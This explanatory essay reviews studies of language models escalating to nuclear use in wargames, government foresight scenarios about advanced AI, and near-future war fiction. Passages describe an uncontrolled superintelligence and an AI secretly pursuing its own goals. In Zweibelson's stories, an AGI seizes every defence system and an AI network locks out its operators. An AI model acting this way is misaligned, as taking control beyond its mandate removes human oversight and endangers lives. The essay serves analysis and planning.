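*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes a crisis between two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, that want the same province. Models played the two leaders, and another model turned their plans into a story of the following year. Some leaders were told to avoid war at all costs (doves), and others to pursue their country's aims even if that meant war (hawks). Two doves went to war in 1 of 20 games, a dove and a hawk in 4, and two hawks in 14.

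Hogan and Brennen warn against putting much trust in the exact figures. The model that wrote the story also decided whether the leaders' plans led to fighting. Their software can instruct this model to "include unexpected consequences", which might explain why war broke out between two leaders determined to avoid it.

### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made these games well known. In each game, eight invented nations, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 days. Each day, a nation could take up to three of 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. Five models each played ten games from each of three opening situations (calm, an invasion and a cyberattack).

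The researchers gave each action a score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for business as usual, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. It therefore took 30 conciliatory actions to cancel out one nuclear attack. These are the results from the calm opening:

| Model | Average escalation score | Nuclear actions per game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 1.2 |
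| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 20.4 |

Every model escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. It wrote "We have it! Let's use it" as its reasoning for one nuclear attack. Another time, it gave the opening text of *Star Wars* as its strategic reasoning and then proposed peace negotiations.

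In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the calm version with a small model from the French company Mistral. They reduced the average escalation score by 48% by lowering only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation before acting reduced the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. The nations still escalated over the two weeks, but less.

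Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But if 50 words can make a model this much calmer, a different 50 could presumably make it more aggressive. Calmer models also aren't always safer. In the George Mason University game, China attacked Taiwan's outlying islands when a cautious model played the American side.

Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people, using the Hoover Institution's game about a Taiwan crisis. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated teams of players, in 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the 48 human teams did. The figure was 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models chose more often than people to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI weapon pick targets. Teams that began by de-escalating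 became aggressive in the second turn 65% of the time when they were human and 86% of the time when GPT-4o simulated them.

The models were poor substitutes for people in other ways. Their simulated players hardly ever disagreed, even when instructed to. Describing all the players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese boats when the brief included the President's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation.

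Hogan and Brennen's hawks and doves did behave differently, but their descriptions specified goals rather than temperaments. Models may respond more to instructions about what to achieve than to descriptions of their character.

### Nuclear crises between frontier models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed study so far. Its games were between two invented nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, each led by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once,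 for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, a limited strike on a military target. This figure may be slightly too high because Payne counts every move at or above that level, and two of the higher options are only threats.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% of games | 79% | 64% |
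| Reached the level of threats against cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

No model made a concession, although eight of the 30 options were concessions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

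GPT-5.2's behavior varied most between games. Without a deadline, it reached the level of nuclear use in one of its six appearances. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it did so in all eight. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns and then, with defeat approaching, ordered several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets". Under the wargame's accident rule, a nuclear move has a 5–15% chance of becoming more extreme than the player intended. The rule turned these strikes into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

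All-out nuclear war happened three times in the games. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused it twice, both times after GPT-5.2 had made an extreme move. These two cases are consistent with Karl Mueller's view that accidents alone don't start wars, since GPT-5.2 had decided to escalate and the accident only determined how far the escalation went.

Payne suspects that training made GPT-5.2 less likely to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat overrode this effect. However, the crises with deadlines also had different plots from those without, which may explain some of the escalation. In one, the brief warned that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". In another, the enemy was plotting to overthrow the government, and the brief advised that "all options must be considered". Such briefs would probably lead a human player to escalate too. But GPT-5.2 had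 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike crisis, when the game did not enforce a deadline, which is some evidence that the deadline itself mattered.

The scoring also rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game regardless of how many civilians had died. The models could see which side was gaining territory, though not the scoring formula.

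The outcome also depended on which models were playing. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis without a deadline, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. In the same crisis, Claude and Gemini soon threatened each other's cities.

### The same weapons, a different objective

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected to see similar escalation. In their game, two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, face a military crisis over an old border dispute. The models set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu.

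In the first version, the two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and they avoided both war and demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

One possible explanation for escalation is the objective a game sets, rather than the model's disposition. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) instead attribute it to training data, which contains much more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about how to calm a crisis.

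League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they admit that they cannot tell which explanation is right. If nuclear use really happened in half of all such games, three games in a row would still avoid it one time in eight. But other results also suggest that objectives matter. When Rivera and colleagues removed the nations' goals, GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions. (GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 showed no clear change, but they had taken very few to begin with.)

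An objective can't fully explain why a model uses nuclear weapons in a wargame, because many governments want to settle a border dispute on their own terms and don't use nuclear weapons to do it. The model must also treat the objective as worth a nuclear war.

### How rare nuclear use becomes common

The largest study seems to contradict Payne's. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about 151 situations, 76 of them crises that could escalate. They asked every version of each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crises, each model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time and threatened it in 8–22% of answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use, whereas the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use in 86% of its games against itself and the other models in Payne's study.

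Part of the difference comes from the length of the games. Jensen and colleagues asked for one decision at a time, while an average game in Payne's study had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If a model chose nuclear use in 2% of decisions, and each decision were independent, 47% of games that long would include at least one nuclear attack. For 95% of games to include one, the rate would have to be about 9%. The rest of the difference probably comes from the scoring, the higher stakes and how each side reacts to the other.

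The rules for ending a game matter too. Every contest in Payne's tournament produced a winner. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes simulations in which nuclear use was usually limited and the most common results were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining.

Models' choices also depend on which state they advise. In the benchmark, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States, in otherwise identical crises. This could reflect real differences in nuclear policy. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate less, by at most eight percentage points.

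*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study of a dispute over Greenland, found that the prompt's wording had a clearer effect. All eight models escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion and much less when it emphasised norms.

### Does the model think it is only a game?

A model may use nuclear weapons because it treats the crisis as a story. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real consequences. When they instead said that it was purely a simulation, the average escalation score did not change significantly. The models might behave the same way in a real crisis, or they might have treated both versions as fiction, since the countries had names like Purple and Orange.

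Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. They answered when the question was a move in a board game, so the fictional setting clearly affects at least some models. In the game, a nuclear attack always won and the enemy could not retaliate. Four of the nine models launched in more than 80% of games in every situation and language. This is weak evidence about real war, because a person playing a board game might well do the same.

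When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of games in English and in none of 30 games in Japanese. With the English brief, the launch rate rose to 93% when the model was told to write its analysis in English, and was 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned the moral cost and the millions of lives at stake, although the brief mentioned neither. The surprisingly large effect of an instruction about language is a good reason to distrust any result that depends on one wording.

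### Separating the causes

To find out where escalation comes from, researchers need to change one part of a game at a time and keep everything else the same:

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Play one game with several models, and with one model before and after safety training | Some models escalate much more than others |
| The objective | Remove the instruction to win the dispute | Nuclear use falls |
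| The menu | Let models describe their own moves, or offer fewer nuclear options | Nuclear use falls |
| The adjudicator | Give identical moves to several adjudicators, or stop rewarding the more extreme side | The same moves lead to different outcomes, or models escalate less |
| The fictional setting | Put the same decision inside realistic staff work, with no mention of a game | Models become more cautious |

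Six of the 30 options in Payne's game are at or above the level of tactical nuclear use. If both players picked options at random, at least one of them would reach that level in more than 99% of games of average length, which makes the 95% figure less striking.

League and Dawson's games differed from Payne's in both the objective and the menu, and they do not know which difference mattered. The obvious next step is to run one crisis in four versions: with both an objective and a menu, with only the objective, with only the menu, and with neither. If nuclear use fell from 95% of games to 50%, about 15 games of each version, or 60 in all, would usually be enough to detect the drop. The test would need no human players, whereas a similar test of the rules of Intelligence Rising would need about 780 people.

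People should also play the same games, because without human results researchers can't tell whether Payne's models were unusually aggressive or whether his game makes almost everyone aggressive. If experienced officials also used nuclear weapons in most games, the rules would be the more likely cause of the models' aggression.

### From the game to a real crisis

Running a game thousands of times gives a precise estimate of what a model does in that game, but it does not make the game more realistic. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the more immediate question is what happens when a model advises the people making those decisions.

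When a language model serves as an adviser, its inconsistency may matter as much as its aggression. Jensen and colleagues compared five answers to each question about a crisis and found that all five agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some answers and something milder in others. Two officials could ask the same model the same question and get opposite advice.

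Games between models cannot show whether officials are more likely to ignore bad advice or to trust it because it sounds confident. A better test would compare human teams with and without a model's advice, as Scale AI has proposed for American wargames, and see which teams escalated more.

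## Government and institutional foresight scenarios

Foresight teams write several contrasting scenarios and ask which policies would work in each, because a government planning for advanced AI cannot know whether trouble will come from a rival state, an uncontrollable model or mass unemployment. Forecasts like *AI 2027* follow one course of events, so they are little help if events go differently.

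### From thirty futures to five

In March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part in a one-day scenario exercise in Ottawa. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted it with the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, starts from three uncertainties about 2030: how capable AI will be, on a five-level scale from hardly better than today to superintelligence; whether people will be able to control it; and whether many developers, two or only one will be at the frontier.

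That gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 possible futures, too many to plan for, so they kept five. They favoured extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them. They also kept two in which people can control a superintelligence. They consider this highly unlikely, but some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

| Future in 2030 | Who has the most advanced AI | Main danger | How war could enter |
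|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Many companies, with AI little better than in 2026 | Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Cheap autonomous weapons help terrorists and smaller powers, but the balance between superpowers hardly changes |
| Precarious Precipice | Many companies and states, with AI just short of AGI | Too much dependence on AI, or too little use of it | A sudden advance, such as a way to find mobile nuclear missiles, undermines deterrence |
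| Hypercompetition | Two or more owners of controllable superintelligences | War between the owners | Rivals misjudge each other, especially early on |
| Hyperpower | One owner of a controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | A rival attacks before the owner's lead grows too large |
| Rogue superintelligence | Nobody controls it | Human extinction | The AI may design weapons for human allies while it still needs them |

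War is the main danger in only one of the five scenarios, Hypercompetition. In one version of it, the United States and China each control a superintelligence, and neither can be confident of winning a war without suffering badly. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think this could settle into a stable balance, particularly if the AIs advise both governments that peace is in their interest. In the other version, five companies own the superintelligences and may fight each other using the armed forces of governments they control.

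The set leaves out futures in which AI has reached AGI but not superintelligence by 2030, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect superintelligence to follow almost at once. The period between the two may be short, but if Fearon is right about preventive war, it could also be the most dangerous. When the workshop participants discussed an American superintelligence, several called nuclear confrontation "the first and main risk", and one thought an adversary might start it before the gap became too big.

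### Testing policies against the futures

The next step is to check whether a policy would help in each future. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call a policy "no regrets" if it would be useful in most or all of them. Better cyberdefence qualifies, since hackers are a threat even if AI stalls. A "necessary bet" guards against the worst outcome in a particular future. One example is an agreement on how countries use their superintelligences, which matters only if several countries have superintelligence.

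Planners usually carry out "no-regrets" policies, which help in every scenario, and only prepare "bets", which help in some. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend starting on both now, because AI could advance too suddenly for governments to catch up later. They also suggest that rival powers consider protocols for predictable, graduated sabotage, an idea they take from Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

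But some bets work against each other. Antitrust measures could stop one company from owning the only superintelligence, which makes tyranny less likely. They could also leave several owners competing, the future in which Cass-Beggs and da Mota most fear war. One participant observed that the riskiest futures were those in which the fewest people controlled superintelligence. A government that acted on this would have to accept a greater danger of war, and the five futures give it no way to judge whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

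### A European set with a war in it

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, goes further and describes a war between the United States and China. Its team used a more elaborate version of the same method, listing 25 factors and reducing them to nine yes-or-no questions. Two of these were whether AI could make AI research at least three times as fast and whether the leading American developer was less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival.

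Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded the inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant ones and grouped the rest into about ten stories. One of its rules excluded any US–China arms race in which AI had not yet automated AI research, which removed 128 of the 512 combinations. This assumption is doubtful because governments could easily start an arms race over drones and hacking tools before then.

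The published set has five futures with two endings each:

| Future | The two endings | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI becomes an ordinary tool, or hackers cause havoc with freely available models | Cyberattacks, while talk of an AI arms race fades |
| Big AI | AI workers drive growth, or a few firms grow too strong for governments to challenge | Mainly between companies and governments, because China lacks chips |
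| Diplomacy | A treaty licenses advanced AI, or a partial pause gives way to competition | Secret military AI projects, and American hopes of an advantage in a war over Taiwan |
| Arms race | War over Taiwan, or a nuclear standoff followed by a truce | Theft, sabotage and open threats between the United States and China |
| Take-off | AI brings abundance, or secretly pursues its own goals | Cyberattacks and a narrowly avoided bioterrorist attack |

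The Centre for Future Generations bases its scenarios on two variables, how fast AI improves and whether one developer dominates. RAND's eight scenarios for how AGI could affect the rise and fall of nations also depend largely on how centralised AGI development is.

In the arms race, China steals American model weights in 2027. In February 2028 an American cyberattack cuts much of the power to China's main AI site and sets it back a month. China's president fears that superhuman AI could soon let America neutralise China's nuclear weapons. In July the president offers a joint pause on military AI and links the offer to China's actions on Taiwan. Washington refuses because it could not verify Chinese compliance.

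In the ending called "Hot war", Chinese troops land on Taiwan a month later. Both sides have automated much of their command, so retaliatory strikes start within seconds. When the war turns against China, its president orders strikes on American data centres that support military operations. The story ends after the United States hits data centres on the Chinese mainland and warns that it will treat another attack on its AI infrastructure as a nuclear first strike.

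In "Multipolar world", China blockades the island instead. The United States gives it 72 hours to withdraw, China refuses to rule out nuclear action, and the American president offers concessions. Both countries pause some military AI programmes, and outside auditors monitor major data centres and chip factories. Each side still suspects the other of hiding projects, and crises recur. The European Union argues that it cannot inspect systems it does not understand, so it obtains advanced AI of its own.

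The endings diverge when China chooses between an invasion and a blockade, a choice the story doesn't explain. The team originally assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but added the standoff ending after experts argued that governments might act with more restraint. The two endings therefore reflect a disagreement among experts, and give little insight into what would make China choose either course.

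The theft, the sabotage and the worry about Taiwan also appear in *AI 2027*. The experts the Centre consulted included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote that scenario, as well as Cass-Beggs, da Mota and a RAND researcher. Where these works agree on how a crisis would unfold, it is partly because the same people contributed to them.

### What governments have published

The best-known official series was Global Trends, which the US National Intelligence Council published every four years from 1997 to help each administration plan its security strategy. The last edition came out in 2021, before ChatGPT. The council's *Scenarios for 2040* bases its five futures on three questions: how severe global challenges become, how states and other groups deal with each other, and what states prioritise. AI is not one of the questions, but the council's *Emerging Dynamics*, a chapter on trends,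 describes it as a source of power that favours whoever gets it first.

Rivalry between the United States and China dominates three of the five futures, but the two never go to war. In "A World Adrift", China uses economic and military pressure to bring Taiwan to unification talks by 2035, and armed conflict with other Asian powers becomes more likely. In "Competitive Coexistence", trade keeps the risk of major war low, and the rivals rely on cyberattacks, corporate espionage and influence operations. In the chapter on trends, the council's analysts nevertheless judged that the risk of war between states would probably rise over the next 20 years.

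No edition of Global Trends came out in 2025. In August that year Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, abolished the group that wrote the series. Her office, the ODNI, claimed in a fact sheet that the draft broke professional standards to promote a political agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* reports that former officials thought the real problem was what the draft said about climate change. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the series had a political agenda. A later administration may find the series hard to revive, because each edition took months of work under the previous president.

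Britain's Government Office for Science developed five scenarios in 2023 that focused on AI in 2030, and published them in April 2025. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) includes "AI 'Wild West'", "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" and "AI Disappoints". The uncertainties behind the scenarios were how capable and safe AI would be, who would own it, how people would use it, and what the rest of the world would look like. *Policymaking for Frontier AI in 2030*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the last of these as whether there would be more cooperation or more conflict.

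The planners therefore decide in advance how much conflict there is, as one of the conditions under which AI develops. This is reasonable for a ministry that wants to know how AI will affect jobs or hospitals in a hostile world, but less useful for someone who wants to know whether AI will lead to conflict.

In June 2026 the office replaced the British futures, citing big increases in AI's capabilities, investment and use, and "dramatic shifts in geopolitics", as quoted in The Living Library's *AI Scenarios 2030*. There are again five futures, and the new set explicitly covers security and geopolitics. They range from slow, less disruptive progress to a take-off, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

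### Who starts the trouble

All these scenarios come from the United States or its allies. The National Intelligence Council described China and Russia as leading the "revisionist" powers that want to change the international order. It also judged that China's leaders expected Taiwan to move closer to reunification by 2040, possibly under sustained coercion.

In Ottawa, some participants called a Chinese superintelligence "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and the group identified no benefits from one. They were less worried about an American superintelligence because they saw the United States as an ally with similar values. When asked what would happen if American politics changed, some suggested that Canada should simply hope to be on America's good side. But when the group discussed an American superintelligence in detail, some participants thought Washington might use it to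 strike its adversaries.

The Centre for Future Generations spreads the blame more evenly. China steals the weights and invades Taiwan, but the United States sabotages China's AI site and rejects the pause. It also infuriates the European Union by giving no warning before it blocks European firms from selling chipmaking equipment to China. A Chinese team might begin the same story with American export controls and treat the theft as a response. Readers would then probably draw different conclusions about which government needed deterring, even though the events would barely change.

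### Why official futures stop short of war

Experts are willing to discuss a great-power war. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2025* (2025), which draws on the views of nearly 350 experts, begins its picture of 2035 with another world war that could bring China and the United States into direct conflict. Participants in Ottawa discussed nuclear first strikes and the "annihilation of Taiwan", but CIGI's finished narratives include only a heightened risk of war, not war itself.

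Diplomacy is probably the main reason. If a British government document described a Chinese invasion in 2028, Beijing could read it as an accusation, and Taipei could read it as a hint that Britain would help. A disclaimer that it was not government policy would not entirely prevent this. A think tank runs less diplomatic risk, and the Ottawa participants spoke under a rule that kept their names out of the record.

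The intended readers also matter, because a war would overwhelm everything else in a scenario written for officials who deal with employment or health, and defence ministries have their own wargames. Habit may also play a part. In an essay for SMA, a former chair of the National Intelligence Council wrote that an earlier edition of Global Trends had done "pretty well" but had relied too much on straight-line projection. This method tends to miss a great-power war because it would be a sharp break from the trend.

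Cautious wording makes a scenario less useful for planning, because an official who reads that the risk of war is "heightened" has nothing specific to prepare for. A scenario that describes a "hot war" gives a government questions it could start answering now, such as how it would respond to a missile strike on a data centre and who could halt an automated counterattack.

### Planning without probabilities

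None of the futures described here comes with a probability. The Centre for Future Generations considered adding probabilities but wanted readers to concentrate on the decisions that lead to each future. Leaving them out lets people who disagree about the odds work on the same plan, and it keeps readers from mistaking a guess for a measurement. The odds also depend partly on what readers decide to do.

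But a government sometimes has to choose between futures. Suppose it could break up its leading AI project, and that the world is heading for either one superintelligence or several. If there would be only one, breaking up the project prevents harm worth 60. If there would be several anyway, it makes war more likely and does harm worth 20. With p as the chance of a single superintelligence, breaking up the project is worthwhile if

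60p > 20(1 − p), which is the same as p > 25%.

The government does not need an exact figure, but it does need to know whether p is nearer 10% or 50%.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments should prepare for AGI or superintelligence even if the chance of either within five years were only 5%, because so much is at stake. This works well for cheap measures. If an emergency plan costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 100, it is worth having at any probability above 1%. If a ban on AGI cost 10 and prevented the same loss, the probability would have to exceed 10%. Their recommendations include both emergency plans and a ban until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable, and the 5% argument supports the plans much more easily. (Anyone who counts human extinction as a loss far greater than 100 will reach the ban sooner.)

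Both teams left out probabilities, but they still made rough estimates when they dropped some futures as implausible. Readers will make their own, perhaps by assuming that one war among ten endings means a 10% chance. The teams could avoid this by publishing each expert's rough odds separately, which would show how far the experts disagree without presenting an average as a forecast.

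## Near-future war fiction about AI and cyber conflict

Novelists can describe the war that official planners leave out, because foreign ministries are unlikely to protest about a thriller and readers expect the fighting to start. Three American novels stand out for their military following. P. W. Singer, a strategist, and August Cole, a former defence reporter, wrote *Ghost Fleet* (2015). Elliot Ackerman, a novelist and former Marine, and James Stavridis, a retired admiral and former NATO supreme commander in Europe, wrote *2034* (2021) and *2054* (2024).

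In Carnegie Council's *2054, with Elliot Ackerman and Admiral James Stavridis* (2024), Stavridis calls the pair's novels cautionary rather than predictive. He compares them to Cold War works like *On the Beach* and *Dr. Strangelove*, which tried to frighten people out of a war with the Soviet Union. Ackerman and Stavridis's novels are most useful for their descriptions of how one failure leads to the next, because planners can check whether those mechanisms would work.

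### The same flaw in every weapon

*Ghost Fleet* begins after a global economic crash. Workers riot across China, and the military ousts the Communist leaders instead of putting down the riots, according to Publishers Weekly. The new government of officers and businessmen wants to control the western Pacific, where it has found a huge gas field, and attacks the United States with Russian help.

In the novel *Ghost Fleet* (2015), China's attack on the United States starts in orbit, where Chinese astronauts disable American satellites with lasers. Missiles destroy most of the Pacific Fleet, and troops overrun Hawaii. American forces can hardly respond because China has hidden malware in the computer chips inside their equipment. China can also find and sink American nuclear submarines at sea, which helps to explain why the invasion of American territory does not lead to a nuclear war. AI has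 only a small part, mostly in drones and in software that sifts through data from constant surveillance.

The infected chips are the novel's best idea, because they show how backups that share a part can all fail at once. Suppose a ship can survive with any one of its five defensive systems, and each has a 10% chance of containing a sabotaged chip. The chance that all five systems fail is 1 in 100,000 if their chips come from unrelated suppliers, but 1 in 10 if they all use the same chip.

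The United States recovers by using resources that do not share the flaw. The Navy brings back retired ships from before the digital age (the ghost fleet of the title), companies make spare parts with 3D printers, and the hacker group Anonymous attacks China's networks. The United States retakes Hawaii, and the war ends with the two countries roughly where they started.

Singer and Cole supported the novel's technology with nearly 400 endnotes. Endnotes can show that a weapon exists or is in development, but not that it will work in battle, and some of the novel's guesses have held up much better than others. *Imagining World War III*, a review in The National Interest, notes that swarms of cheap drones often decide the novel's battles while expensive equipment struggles. This was a good guess. In Ukraine, cheap drones have destroyed large numbers of tanks, and uncrewed boats have sunk Russian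 warships, although people have steered most of these craft individually rather than in swarms.

The American counter-offensive also depends on the destroyer *Zumwalt*'s railgun, which fires shells with electromagnetic force (Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Ghost Fleet*). The US Navy halted work on its railgun in 2021 and never fitted one to the ship.

### Escalation without information

In *2034*, American destroyers in the South China Sea stop to help a Chinese trawler that seems to be in trouble but is bait. A cyberattack cuts the ships off from each other and from Washington, and Chinese aircraft sink two of them. Two American carrier groups then arrive to fight, and by the end China has destroyed 37 warships, according to a review in the Asian Review of Books. Meanwhile, somebody remotely takes control of an American stealth jet and delivers it to Iran.

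A reviewer for NDU Press (2021), the publisher of America's National Defense University, doubts that American cyberdefences would be so easy to surprise. The American response resembles the one in *Ghost Fleet*. Deb (2023) writes in an Indian defence journal that crews have to relearn forgotten skills on older weapons.

The war then becomes nuclear in a few steps:

| Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|
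| Russia | Cuts undersea internet cables, which causes blackouts across the United States |
| China | Invades Taiwan |
| United States | Destroys the Chinese port of Zhanjiang with a nuclear weapon |
| China | Destroys San Diego and Galveston |
| United States | Sends aircraft to destroy three more Chinese cities, including Shanghai |
| India | Attacks a Chinese aircraft carrier and shoots down most of the American aircraft |
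| An American pilot | Gets through to Shanghai and kills more than 30 million people |

The cable sabotage is technically unconvincing because internet traffic within the United States travels mostly over land. Cutting undersea cables would isolate Americans from other continents but would not black out the Midwest. The political mechanism is more convincing. Russia means the sabotage as a show of force, but it sets off a nuclear exchange that China had not expected, according to a review from American University. A third country can therefore make a crisis much worse without intending to, while the American president knows very little about what is happening. Most games with only American and Chinese teams leave out this possibility.

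The war ends with a peace conference in New Delhi, and India emerges as the strongest power. A reviewer in the Asian Review of Books asks why China does not retaliate for Shanghai by destroying New York or Los Angeles. A reviewer in a Department of Defense journal likewise calls the end of the nuclear exchange the least realistic part of the book. The reviewers are probably right, because India's intervention removes a carrier and some aircraft but leaves China and the United States with their long-range missiles.

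In an interview replayed in KMUW's *In '2084,' authors fictionalize global threats as a real world warning* (2026), Stavridis says that a rising power's challenge to an established one nearly always leads to war. This is too strong, since the United States overtook Britain around 1900 without fighting it.

### A death that nobody can explain

*2054* takes place twenty years after that war. President Ángel Castro, who has been in office for ten years, collapses during a speech. Experts on the news blame exhaustion, but he dies, and doctors find a mysterious growth on his heart. The most likely explanation is that somebody has learned to edit a person's genes from a distance.

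*2054* (Ackerman and Stavridis, 2024) opens with a prologue, set three years before the main story, that gives readers a clue the characters lack. It consists of broken phrases that seem to be a machine's thoughts. The narrator looks for a particular human, plans to speed up the growth of that person's cells, and waits for a moment when a crowd is watching. Its stated reason is to avoid a disaster. The reviewer at Mal Warwick on Books still finished the novel unsure whether a human or an AI had killed the president.

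In the novel, several countries, including the United States, Nigeria, India and Brazil, are racing towards the Singularity, the merger of human and machine intelligence. *'2054' Is a Novel of the New Atomic Bomb* (2024) reports that the novelists compare this to the race for the atomic bomb. Ackerman told the Carnegie Council that the race is zero-sum because whoever wins it will have a vast advantage over everybody else. *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's essay start from much the same belief.

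In *2054*, fighting threatens to break out within the United States. Castro's supporters, the Dreamers, deny that anyone killed him, and their opponents, the Truthers, do not believe them. *'2054' Explores America's Precarious Future in a World Dominated By AI* (Caltrider, 2023) describes commanders who must choose whether to join or suppress attempted coups. Stavridis says that by the end of the book, AI is changing how the whole nation perceives events. Votel's review for The Cipher Brief, also titled *2054*, calls the finish explosive and the conclusion surprisingly human, whereas Kirkus Reviews (2024) found the threat unconvincing and the ending anticlimactic.

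In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players know they are under attack but not who is responsible. The characters in *2054* first have to establish that an attack has happened. When a weapon's effects look like an illness, a government that waits for proof may leave itself open to another killing, but accusing a rival too soon may start a war over a natural heart attack.

### A war between machines

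In these novels, people make most of the decisions that turn a crisis into a war. In his article *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Marine Corps University Press, 2026), the military theorist Ben Zweibelson imagines a war in which they make almost none. The article opens and closes with short fiction.

In the opening story, OpenAI announces AGI in late 2026, and China follows in 2027 through theft and reverse-engineering. Both countries prosper while preparing for war. In 2030 the American AGI asks for access to every defence system, arguing that nothing else can stop an attack by its Chinese counterpart. It takes control on 27 May. Within 12 hours the Chinese AGI concludes that an American attack is almost certain and responds, and the two destroy each other. Nearly all advanced technology stops working within hours, which sets humanity back to the seventeenth century and leaves neither country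 knowing who won.

International rules forbid an AGI to harm any human, and the two AGIs seem to obey, since they attack only each other and the technology around them. But the seventeenth-century world supported about half a billion people, and more than eight billion are alive today, so most of them would starve. The story illustrates how an AI could follow a safety rule exactly and still cause the disaster the rule was supposed to prevent.

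Zweibelson calls this kind of conflict "phantasmal war", a war that people cannot perceive or understand. It may also attack a society's shared sense of what is real. In the closing story, China announces its own AGI and threatens Taiwan. Almost overnight, 80% of Taiwanese people stop wanting to resist. The only visible difference is that the other 20% tend not to use computers or certain social media. Russia then sets off four nuclear weapons in orbit, which leads to the loss of every satellite in low and medium orbits. The United States and its allies respond with an AI defence network. Twenty-seven national leaders promise that humans will control it, but a week later it locks its operators out.

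The two AGIs in the opening story fight a war that destroys them both, while those in *AI 2027* make a deal because war would be wasteful. Zweibelson borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the top of the world order, and expects a superintelligence to eliminate any rival whatever the consequences. This does not explain why two minds far beyond human ability would choose such a war. Perhaps neither could trust the other's promises, but the story does not show them trying to bargain.

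The story also conflicts somewhat with the article's advice. Zweibelson wants democracies to reach AGI first and suggests that a lead of one or two years might give them enough time to make it safe. In the story, America reaches AGI first and keeps improving it for three years, but still loses everything.

The novels have an advantage for planners because a president or an admiral could have chosen differently at each step. Planners can put wargame players in the same position and see what they do. In Zweibelson's opening story, the last important choice is whether to give the AGI control, so players would have nothing to do afterwards.

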